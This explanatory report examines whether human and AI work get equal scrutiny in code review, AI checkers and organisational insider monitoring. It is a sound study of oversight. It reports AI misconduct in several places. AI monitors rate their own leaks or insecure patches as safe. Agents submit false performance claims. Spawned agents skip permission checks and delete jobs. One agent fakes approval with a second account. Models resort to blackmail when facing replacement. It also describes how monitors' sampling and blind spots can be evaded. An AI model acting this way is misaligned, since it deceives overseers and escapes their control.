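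AI code can need more fixes after review than human code even if reviewers scrutinise both equally. Suppose 10 per cent of AI changes and 6 per cent of human changes contain a bug when submitted, and reviewers miss 40 per cent of the bugs in each group. Then 4 per cent of AI changes and 2.4 per cent of human changes will need repair. The same rates would result if 8 per cent of each group contained a bug, but reviewers missed half of the AI bugs and only 30 per cent of the human ones. The rate of later fixes is therefore not enough to show whether reviewers were more lenient with AI code.

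Qi and colleagues tested agents' code more directly, by running it. They studied 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make software faster, and tested 30 that maintainers had merged. Of these, 18 delivered the claimed improvement by the researchers' criterion, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The researchers did not run human changes in the same way, so the results show that review lets through false claims by agents, but they don't show whether it is stricter with people.

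The maintainers' decisions depended more on the agent's history than on the evidence it offered. The share of changes they accepted rose from between 31 and 37 per cent to 70 per cent as an agent's track record in the project improved, while changes that came with tests were no more likely to be accepted than others. Qi and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by Tsay and colleagues that human contributors' earlier dealings with a project also raised the odds of acceptance more than including tests did. Reviewers may therefore relax their scrutiny of familiar people and agents alike, a habit that the XZ Utils attacker exploited.

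### One dataset, different answers

Several of these studies use AIDev but report different results, partly because they select different pull requests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* includes projects with 100 stars, and about 65 per cent of its requests come from one agent, OpenAI's Codex. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) requires 500 stars and excludes requests that were still open. Maintainers merged 61 per cent of the remaining 11,048 requests, ten percentage points less than in the larger selection. Merge rates also differ widely between agents, and maintainers merged only 43 per cent of the requests from GitHub's Copilot. A different mix of agents can therefore change the average even if reviewers behave the same way.

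Another difference is who counts as the author. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that AIDev doesn't distinguish an agent working by itself from one that a person has directed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) therefore splits the requests by account, treating those from bots' accounts as AI work and those from people's accounts as joint work. If a developer posts an agent's code under her own name, it counts as joint work, even though the same code would count as AI work if it came from a bot's account.

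The human side of the comparison is even less certain. AIDev contains 6,618 pull requests classed as human but, according to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), not their reviews or comments, so each research team has to collect these itself. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 of the 6,618, or about 16 per cent, because bots or AI agents had written them. A team that kept them would partly be comparing AI agents with bots and other agents.

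Errors can also arise when one paper cites another. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that 61.4 per cent of AI requests had no recorded human review, but the share based on the counts by Duma and colleagues is 84.1 per cent.

Symmetric oversight depends most on whether the developer who invoked an agent can count as the reviewer of its code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied a different collection of GitHub requests and found that this developer was the only person who examined the code in 40.1 per cent of AI requests. AI code gets independent review more often than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if she counts as an author reviewing her own work.

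Agarwal and colleagues also find that the share of merged AI changes with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, roughly the steady rate for human changes. That is encouraging, but hard to compare with Duma and colleagues' finding that 69 per cent of human requests had no recorded human review. The gap between 14 and 69 per cent has nothing to do with AI, since both figures describe code by people. It presumably comes from the choice of projects and what each team counted as a review, and it is far larger than any difference between human and AI code within either study.

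### The same gate, unequal scrutiny

Putting human and AI code through the same formal process doesn't guarantee equal scrutiny. A kernel maintainer may examine an AI-assisted patch more closely than a human one. On GitHub, AI code may instead get less independent scrutiny. In 40.1 per cent of AI pull requests, only the invoking developer examined the code, while Agarwal and colleagues put the comparable share for human pull requests at 21.5 per cent.

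AI code may contain more bugs, which would justify a closer look. A developer who has directed an agent through a small fix may also know the program better than any available reviewer, which could justify merging without approval. To separate the effect of the code from the effect of the author's name, researchers would have to show reviewers identical code under different names. But a project doesn't need to wait for that experiment before deciding who may merge without approval.

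At the online retailer, the engineer who instructs the agent should count as an author of its script. She then can't approve it, just as she can't approve a script she wrote by hand. The company's software should block any change to the live database from being merged without another person's approval, including changes from senior engineers, who are most likely to have the power to skip this step.

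## Whether reviewers treat human and AI work alike

Several experiments have tested whether the author's name alone changes how reviewers respond to code.

### What a label does to human reviewers

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before AI coding tools were in wide use, but the researchers marked some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that the same passage was marked as AI output for some participants but not for others.

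Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer. The label added about five seconds to a six-line passage that normally took 15, and about 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, to a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made almost no difference to very short ones. Short eye jumps between resting points suggest close, line-by-line reading, but the jumps were about the same length with and without the label. Many participants said in interviews that they had read the AI code more thoroughly, but they had mostly just spent more time on it.

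Twenty participants said they had judged all the code the same way, including one engineer who "just decided that it's all code". The other 12 changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI expected its logic to be sound and focused on style and consistency, while those who distrusted it focused on the logic. Reviewers with the same written standard may therefore check different parts of it, depending on what they expect of the author.

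The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time was useful. The label also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review, some repeatedly comparing it with the code, so a label that said only "written by AI" might have added less time.

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested whether reviewers change their decisions when told who wrote the code. Their participants, mostly master's students, chose the better of two repairs for the same security flaw. The researchers then told them that a person had written one and an AI model the other, although AI models had written both, and let them choose again. Participants abandoned their first choice in 32 of 186 cases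 (17 per cent) when told that AI had written it, and in 12 of 186 (6 per cent) when told that a person had.

Students account for the whole difference. The 14 professionals switched in two of 28 decisions under each label, but that is too few decisions to rule out an effect as large as the students'. The procedure also draws more attention to the author than an ordinary review does, because participants learned who had supposedly written the code and then immediately had to decide again. Even so, more than 70 per cent of the explanations for their final choice did not comment on the author.

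*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision labelled as human or AI work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues report in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) that the label had no statistically supported effect on the developers' decisions, but that developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Rahman and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which 37 students accepted changes less often when the changes were labelled as a machine's work. That effect was small, and the machine was a repair tool that predated today's language models.

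Labeling work as human or AI seems to affect how long people look at it more consistently than what they decide. The clearest effect on decisions appeared among students, so a company with experienced engineers shouldn't assume its own reviewers would show the same effect.

### What reviewers say they do

Surveys show a much bigger difference. Rahman and colleagues put matching questions about human and AI pull requests to 239 practitioners in 31 countries.

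| Answer | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often justifies approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer's own reasoning is what most often justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would approve despite a remaining doubt, and record it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Would block the change until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

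The last two rows matter most for symmetric oversight because they concern what happens to the change. If reviewers act as they say they do, they will stop an agent's script more often than an engineer's over the same small doubt, even where the written rule is identical.

But the respondents weren't judging identical code. Of the 158 who explained why AI pull requests were harder to approve, 64 said AI misses project context and 42 complained about the size or number of its changes. These complaints may accurately describe the AI code they had seen. If AI changes need repair more often after merging, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, some extra caution is reasonable, and the survey can't separate that caution from prejudice. But if a company already examines its agent's scripts more closely because of their higher base rate of problems, reviewers who also demanded more evidence for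 those scripts would be counting that rate twice.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) comes closer to comparing like with like because it specified that the changes had already passed their automated tests. It asked reviewers how willing they were to accept the changes without further explanation. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI version and 21 were more willing. Experience with code review made no detectable difference. However, the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional explanation from a human, so the paper treats the gap as an upper bound on the effect of authorship.

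Reviewers' answers also may not match their behaviour. The participants who told Khojah and colleagues that they read AI code more thoroughly were sincere, as far as anyone knows, but their eye movements didn't show this. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers treat human and AI work alike will have to test them.

### AI checkers and their own work

The position of a piece of work in a conversation can affect a language model's verdict on it, a kind of unevenness that a person can't have. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as monitors of code and of actions such as sending email. They presented the work in three ways. In the first, the user supplied the work in a fresh conversation and asked for a rating. In the "previous turn" version, the work appeared as the model's own last reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the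 "same turn" version, the model produced the work and rated it within one reply.

The models tended to rate the same work as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. For code, the researchers could check the ratings by running each patch's tests. They summarised the result with AUROC, the chance that the checker rates a randomly chosen correct patch higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect checker scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

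The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared in the previous turn and 0.89 when it appeared in the same turn. This means the checker rated an incorrect patch above a correct one in about 1 pair in 100 in a fresh conversation, and in about 11 in 100 when it rated its work in the same turn. Moving the patches out of a fresh conversation raised the ratings of incorrect patches more than those of correct ones. A stricter threshold can't fix this, because AUROC measures how well the ratings separate the two kinds of patch regardless of the threshold.

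Some individual ratings changed drastically. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself. In one coding test, a monitor became five times as likely to approve an insecure patch that the model had written after following malicious instructions hidden in the code. Letting a model reason at greater length did not consistently help.

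The effect was much weaker, and often absent, when the work in the model's own turn came from another model. In the coding test, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in that case. This makes the problem easy to overlook, since developers often evaluate a monitor on a fixed set of examples that it did not write. The monitor would pass that evaluation and then do worse on its own work.

In fresh conversations, telling a model that a patch was its own or another model's usually moved its average rating of the patch by less than half a point out of ten. Whether the model appeared in the conversation as the patch's author mattered far more than what it was told.

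Suppose the retailer asks its agent to review every database script, including the ones the agent wrote. The engineer's script arrives as a new message, while the agent's script is already in the conversation as its own work. The agent will probably be more lenient with its own script, even though the same written rule applies to both. Khullar and colleagues used short tasks and models that are no longer the newest, so the size of the effect in a long session with a current agent is unknown.

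### Labels, style and conflicting results

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that a label alone can change a model's verdict. Ten models each assembled sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so the wording could not reveal which model had chosen them. The models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. On average, they gave a set 0.43 points more when the label read "your own selection" than when it attributed the set to another language model, while the real source had no effect on the scores.

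All ten models favoured work labelled as their own. Six of them both raised its scores and lowered the scores of work credited to others.

The disagreement with Khullar and colleagues is smaller than it sounds. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7 per cent of the scale's length, and the half point that Khullar and colleagues regard as a weak effect is 5 per cent of theirs. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, the label changed the overall score by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale, and it lowered the scores for feasibility. The stated author may well have a modest effect on judgments of both stories and code. The effect could be larger for stories because a judge can check whether a patch passes its tests but has less evidence about the quality of a story idea.

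These labels compared a model with other models, but symmetric oversight needs a comparison between humans and models. Chae and colleagues cite a study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which AI judges favoured work credited to an expert, then to a human, then to a language model. If that holds for code, an AI monitor that is shown who wrote each script could judge the agent's scripts more harshly than the engineer's.

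Without labels, most of the models still gave their own sets higher scores. But this preference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and how strictly each judge scored, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. For example, Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets more than a point above the others, but nearly all the other judges rated them highly too.

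AI reviewers can favour AI work even when nobody tells them who wrote it. In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 human papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had AI models write papers on matching topics. Three other models then reviewed both sets.

| AI reviewer | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 71% |
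| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 71% |

To test whether the AI papers were simply better, the researchers took the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the AI paper and showed them to people who didn't know who had written them. These annotators preferred the human paper in 57 per cent of their judgements and the AI paper in 33 per cent, and the rest were ties. This is good evidence that the AI reviewers' strongest preferences did not match those of people. But there were only 30 judgements, all on pairs chosen for being extreme, so the result doesn't show that the human papers were better overall.

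Writing style is a likely cause. When an AI model reworded 40 per cent of the text in human papers without changing their content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the 6 needed for acceptance. DeepSeek models wrote the AI papers, but Gemini, from another company, favoured them about as strongly as the DeepSeek reviewer did. The bias therefore looks more like a general preference for AI prose than a preference for a model's own work, which fits Chae and colleagues' finding that self-preference vanished in a task without prose.

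A judge can treat human and AI work alike and still be inaccurate. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight older models judge functions written by people and by AI. The best of them, GPT-4-turbo, approved half of the incorrect Java functions and rejected 28 per cent of the correct ones. A checker with those error rates would give the retailer little protection.

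The study also shows why comparing average scores for human and AI work can mislead. The researchers kept only programming problems where the human solution passed its tests, so all the human code was correct by that measure, while some of the AI code was not. A fair judge would therefore have scored the human code higher. A gap in scores is evidence of bias only if the human and AI work is equally good or, better still, identical.

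### Remedies and their costs

Hiding the author's name is the obvious remedy for a label effect, and it seems practical with human reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that AI-written code has no stable visual signature and cites a laboratory study in which 28 people could not reliably recognise it without help. In a small team, though, everyone may know who was working on what.

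It may be harder to hide authorship from model reviewers. From the choice of story elements alone, a simple statistical program could identify which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7 per cent of the time, five times as often as by chance. The judges in that experiment didn't seem to use this clue, but ordinary code and prose contain many more. Hiding names also doesn't stop reviewers from preferring a certain style, as those in the study by Li and colleagues did without seeing any names.

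The main drawback of hiding whether a person or an AI made a change is that reviewers lose useful information. A laboratory study, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), found that participants who knew a language model had written the code were better at checking and repairing it. They searched the code more actively but had a higher mental workload. Investigators also need to know where a change came from if it later causes an outage.

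The retailer can record who did the work but withhold the name until the reviewer has given a first verdict. The reviewer may then change the verdict, with a written reason. This keeps most of the benefit of both hiding and showing the name. Iannone and colleagues used nearly this procedure, and they could count 44 changes of mind among 372 decisions only because they had recorded the first choices. The extra step takes time, so the retailer might reserve it for changes to the live database.

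For an AI checker, the cheapest remedy is a new conversation containing the action and the records needed to judge it. This removes the advantage that the agent's own work gets from its position. The company has to pay for the model to reread the material, whereas a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse what the model has already processed. Given a fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89, that saving doesn't seem worthwhile for anything important.

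Using a different model as the checker also helps, because the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured was strongest when a model judged its own output. The company then needs a second supplier, who will also see its code. A different model only partly solves the problem, since models tend to make similar mistakes and reviewers from two other companies still favoured the papers that DeepSeek's models had written.

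Human spot checks can expose a preference that all the available models share. The checkers shouldn't know who wrote the work, or their reactions to the authorship label will affect the result. They also need enough expertise to disagree with the model, which makes the checks expensive. Li and colleagues needed 13 annotators with graduate training to compare 15 pairs of papers.

Giving the checker the same instructions for human and AI work is an easy precaution. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models often reject correct code, and misjudge it more often when the prompt asks them to explain their verdict and propose a fix. If the retailer asked for a yes or no on the engineer's scripts and a full critique of the agent's, the difference in prompts alone could create an apparent difference between the scripts.

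### A test with swapped labels

Any organisation can test its own checker by presenting the same actions twice, labelled once as human work and once as AI work. Suppose the retailer has its monitor judge 200 past database scripts this way. The following results are invented.

| | Flagged as human work | Passed as human work |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged as AI work** | 18 | 30 |
| **Passed as AI work** | 12 | 140 |

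The monitor gave the same verdict under both labels on 158 scripts, so only the other 42 can show which label it treats more harshly. If the label made no difference, each of the 42 would be equally likely to be flagged only as AI work or only as human work, so we would expect about 21 of each. The actual counts were 30 flagged only as AI work and 12 only as human work.

McNemar's test, which Rahman and colleagues also used on their paired survey answers, measures how surprising such a split is. With b scripts flagged only as AI work and c flagged only as human work, the statistic is

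(b − c)²/(b + c)

Here the test statistic is 18²/42, or 7.7. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about six times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.006), or eight times by an exact coin-toss calculation, so the label very probably affects the verdicts. The monitor flagged 24 per cent of the scripts when they were labelled as AI work and 15 per cent when they were labelled as human work. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that nine-point difference runs from about three to 15 points.

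The two versions of a script must go to the monitor in separate conversations, or it will detect that they are the same. Human reviewers would remember a script, so the company should give each version to a different reviewer, assigned at random. Differences between reviewers will add disagreements in both directions and make a label effect harder to detect, so the test will need more scripts. The scripts should include real work by both engineers and agents, with true and false labels for each. Reviewers should know that the company sometimes runs such tests, but not which scripts are part of one.

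A significant result doesn't show which label led to the right answer. To find that out, the retailer has to plant faults in some of the scripts. If 24 of the 30 scripts flagged only as AI work contained a planted fault, the checker was missing faults when it believed a person was the author. The retailer should then make it examine human work as carefully as the agent's. If only three of the 30 contained one, the AI label was mostly producing false alarms, and hiding the label until the checker has given its first verdict would be the better remedy.

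A non-significant result needs the same care. If the split had been seven to five, the statistic would be only 0.3, but the confidence interval would still include an increase of about four percentage points in the flag rate due to the AI label. Whether that is small enough depends on how many scripts the monitor reads and how serious a false alarm is.

Swapping labels also detects only the effect of labels. A monitor that ignores them could still rate its own work leniently because of where it appears in the conversation, or prefer scripts with comments in the style of an AI model. The retailer can test for each effect by changing only the feature that might cause it. It could have the agent write 200 scripts and rate each one both in the original conversation and in a new one, or have a model reword the comments in the engineers' scripts without changing the code. McNemar's test works for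 these comparisons too.

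## Monitoring staff and AI agents together inside organisations

To know whether its checker treats engineers and agents alike, an organisation needs records of what both did. Those records are often kept separately, because a security team monitors the staff and someone else, or no one, monitors the agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, plans to bring the two together, in the most direct attempt at symmetric oversight by an AI developer so far.

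### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with deadlines, includes moving toward an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. The company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)".

Anthropic's reasons are to prevent theft or sabotage of its models, to ensure adherence to Claude's constitution (the document that sets out how the models should behave), and to be sure that nobody has manipulated the models' training. The last reason is the best argument for a joint record. When training data turns out to be corrupt, investigators don't know at first whether an employee, an intruder with an employee's login or an AI agent corrupted it. Two teams with separate records could each find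 nothing wrong in their own.

The goal also goes beyond the company's current security standard. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard must withstand. These insiders were still excluded in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's latest risk assessment.

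The public roadmap covers only some of the conditions for symmetric oversight. A single AI analysis of one set of records could well serve as a common checker for staff and agents. But Anthropic does not define "concerning behaviour", give a threshold for flagging it, or say what happens after a flag. If an employee and an agent each changed a training run without approval, the company might stop the agent at once but only send the employee's manager a note. The roadmap also does not specify whether anyone is exempt, such as executives or the people who run the monitor.

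Some of the answers may be in the full version of Anthropic's roadmap. Anthropic has redacted the public version, partly to avoid revealing its defences to attackers, and gives the full one to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

### What the company monitors now

Anthropic kept the goal and its deadline when it updated the roadmap on 19 October 2026, but reported no progress on it. The monitoring it has described elsewhere mostly covers AI. In what the company calls offline monitoring, models read records of internal agent use after the event. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August this covered most internal use of its frontier agents. The company had also cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or to model weights (the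 numerical values that make up a trained model). That step treats people and AI systems alike, but it limits their access and doesn't check what they do with it.

According to the security blog, the monitors read all the output from common agent tools in one category, 25 per cent of high-impact actions by common coding agents, and 0.2 per cent of some other internal traffic. After a second round of filtering, researchers read about 50 records a week themselves.

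If a monitor reads a random share s of all actions, the chance that it reads at least one of k harmful ones is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If reviewers randomly sample 25 per cent of actions, they have a 94 per cent chance of sampling at least one of ten harmful actions. If they sample 0.2 per cent, the chance falls to 2 per cent for ten harmful actions but is 86 per cent for a thousand. Sampling therefore works best on a fault that an agent repeats many times. An employee who sabotages a training run might need only a few actions, so a sampling rate that is adequate for agents could be nearly useless for people.

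Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident in which one employee's exemption from monitoring also exempted AI agents. The employee, whose AI use the company wasn't logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. The company found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. However, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the report as saying that offline monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of the most sensitive systems.

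Another exemption lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors exchanged about 133 million messages with Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons, because their traffic carried a marker for internal use. The same marker switched off the record of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. But the case shows that an exemption for trusted people can also remove the evidence needed to review it.

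OpenAI's account of its internal monitoring, published in March 2026, is narrower and concerns whether the company's coding agents show signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. This AI-only oversight is easier to introduce because it does not assess employees, although the monitor will still read what they ask the agents to do. Like the retailer's narrowest check, it can miss an agent that faithfully carries out a harmful instruction.

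Extra monitoring doesn't always find more problems. Anthropic checked a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training to see whether they fitted Claude's constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. This may be because the existing reviews were good or because the new check had the same blind spots. Planting known faults would help show which explanation is right, and Anthropic could test its joint records the same way before relying on them.

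### What personnel security offers

Organisations that handle secrets or large sums of money have long experience with trusted people who do harm. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) ask how much of that experience applies to AI. Martin used to run the British government's authority on personnel security, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define a human insider as somebody who abuses an organisation's trust in a way that could do harm, and point out that the same definition can cover an AI system.

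The table lists the main measures. Separation of duties, the rule that nobody may complete a sensitive task alone, comes from general security practice, not from the paper.

| Measure | For an employee | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Checks on identity, work history and criminal record | Tests before deployment, and a look at the training data |
| Least access | Only the systems the job requires | Only the systems the task requires |
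| Separation of duties | A second person approves | A person or system the agent doesn't control approves |
| Aftercare | Monitoring, reporting channels and attention from managers | Monitoring, and fresh tests after updates |
| Exit procedures | Withdraw access, and remember what the person still knows | Withdraw access |

Vetting changes most when it is applied to AI agents. An agent has no debts or criminal record to check, but an organisation can test it far more thoroughly than it could any job applicant. Martin and Mercer suggest that a day might be enough to evaluate a language model, given sufficient resources, because the tests run automatically and the model doesn't tire. The results are less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested, and Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk assessment that its models may do this more often than the company believes.

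Vetting also goes out of date. Most known human insiders turned harmful after joining, and an agent's behaviour can change when it encounters new data or someone alters its instructions. An upgraded agent can behave differently from the one it replaces while keeping the same access, and Martin and Mercer note that organisations may examine an upgrade less carefully than the original system.

The principle of least access applies to AI agents almost as it does to employees. Employees tend to collect permissions as they move between jobs because nobody cancels the old ones. An agent can collect them too, perhaps by persuading a systems manager that it can't finish its work without more. But companies have a commercial reason to grant agents broad access, since they use them partly to process more data than a person could. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes it as routine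 for Claude to have enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, an idea the company would have rejected a year earlier.

One remedy is to give an agent its own account. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, describes single-purpose agents with minimal permissions and no human identity attached. Separate accounts also make a joint record more useful, because if an agent works under an engineer's login, nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted, and the company can't calculate an error rate for either.

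Separation of duties is harder to apply to AI agents than it looks. Anthropic already requires two-party approval for access to model weights, according to the security blog, but a rule that counts accounts can mistake one actor for two. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested models that had live internet access and their usual safeguards removed. One agent submitted a change with hidden malicious code to an open-source project, then used a second account under its control to make the change look approved. People can do this too, and the accounts that pressed for Jia Tan's promotion at XZ Utils may have been an example. Two copies of one model aren't really two parties either, since they may share the same flaw. The second approver should be a person or a different kind of system, and somebody has to verify this.

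In personnel security, aftercare is the attention an organisation gives people once they have access. Monitoring, reporting channels and investigations also apply to agents, but the timing differs. Anthropic's guide cites a Ponemon Institute report that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, which is far too slow for an agent. A monitor that Anthropic built for its test environments blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. An employer can block a person's action just as quickly, but has to investigate before dismissing them. An employee in trouble may also need help, and a manager who notices early can sometimes prevent harm that no log would have revealed in time.

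Martin and Mercer see no AI equivalent of the employee who turns against an organisation when leaving it. They argue that current models aren't self-aware, so the prospect of decommissioning alone is unlikely to make one hostile. Simulations that Anthropic published in June 2025 weaken this argument, because models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail when a fictional company planned to replace them. The scenarios were artificial, but the results are a reason to keep monitoring an agent until the organisation has withdrawn the agent's access.

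These measures are sensible, but their effects have rarely been measured. Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for both humans and AI, and much of what they carry over from people to AI agents rests on analogy.

### What monitoring costs the people watched

Employers have monitored staff electronically for decades, so there is better evidence about its effects on people. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with about 23,000 participants and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring increased stress whatever form it took, though workers viewed it more favourably when it was transparent and less invasive.

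The lack of a performance gain matters little for Anthropic, whose aim is to catch rare acts of theft or sabotage, not to make people work faster. The stress finding probably does apply. Another meta-analysis, by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), is more relevant to security. It found a small positive correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour at work. Monitoring may provoke some resentful staff to misbehave, or employers may monitor more where staff already misbehave, and a correlation can't show which. Neither meta-analysis tests whether monitoring prevents serious harm, so there is better evidence for its drawbacks than for its benefits.

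European law permits workplace monitoring but limits it. *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017) concerned an engineer whose employer had banned personal use of company computers. The employer recorded messages from an account he had opened to answer customers, including intimate ones to his fiancée and his brother, and then dismissed him. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to six that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. They had not established whether the employer told him beforehand how extensive the monitoring would be and that it might read his messages.

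Under the ruling, national courts consider whether the employer gave notice in advance, how much it read and for how long, whether it had a legitimate reason, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what happened to the employee as a result, and what safeguards the employee had. These questions have no counterpart for an AI agent, so a company can apply one standard to the actions of staff and AI agents and still owe its staff more care in collecting the records. The court's rulings don't apply to Anthropic's employees in California, but the same questions would matter for its European staff.

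The EU's AI Act also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them at work. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, which could cover an AI that searches records for misconduct. The duty is in the same part of the Act as Article 14, which applies to the listed uses from December 2027. Informing workers is a modest protection, because it gives them no veto. It also places little burden on the employer, since staff who know that a check exists may be less tempted to misuse their access.

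People who know that an AI reads their messages may have their sensitive conversations elsewhere. An agent that works only through company systems can't do this as easily, so the records will describe agents more fully than people. Even an honest researcher may decide not to write down a doubt about a model's safety in case the monitor misreads it, and the company then loses a warning it needed. This is a reason for monitoring to concentrate on actions such as changing a training run, which people have to do through the company's systems, rather than on discussions, which they can have anywhere.

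### Who checks the owner of the checker

A joint record of staff and AI activity gives whoever controls it power over everyone in it. If a chief executive could search the record but nobody could search her activity, she could use it to identify critics and rivals as well as thieves.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why checks on an organisation's leaders matter more as AI improves. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a leader needs fewer willing helpers. The systems might be openly loyal to the heads of an institution, or somebody might have trained a secret loyalty into them. The rules on using AI, and the checks that enforce them, therefore have to bind senior leaders. Monitoring that exempts those leaders leaves out the people best placed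 to misuse the models, and might help them by revealing who objects.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) also raises the concern that power could build up undetected inside an AI company. It recommends different levels of access to internal models, and two dedicated bodies to supervise decisions about using them. It recommends that companies share critical information about these models with cleared staff and government agencies. It is important that outsiders have this information because a board that the company's leaders appointed, or that depends on them for information, isn't a very independent check.

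Anthropic's outside checks mostly concern its published risk assessments. Since April 2026 its Trust has been able to request an external review of these and approve the reviewer. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report. The research organisation METR did review one part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who sees only what the company wrote has no separate information, and the subject of a check shouldn't be able to veto it.

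Earlier, in February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Such a test is stronger evidence than a review of the company's own description of the system. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access, and plans to publish a policy proposal on them by 15 December 2026. The public roadmap doesn't say whether these evaluators will be able to examine the joint records or how Anthropic's leaders use the models.

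Checking who alters a training run or downloads model weights doesn't require access to work that leaders may say has to stay confidential, such as legal advice or merger talks. A flag about the chief executive does have to go to somebody she can't dismiss. Anthropic has a channel for employees to report breaches of its safety policy, with a rule against retaliation. Reports sent through it should stay out of the joint record, or the company's leaders could use the monitor to find out who had complained about them.

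### Designs that limit the cost

Monitoring is least intrusive when it checks actions instead of people. While developing a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, Anthropic began adding digital signatures to all its internal traffic of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and produce. If the text changes in transit, the signature no longer matches, whether an employee, an intruder or another model made the change. Nobody has to read the text or judge its author. So far the signatures have detected one rare and harmless fault. They can't detect someone using an approved route for a bad purpose, so a company would still need people or monitors to judge some actions.

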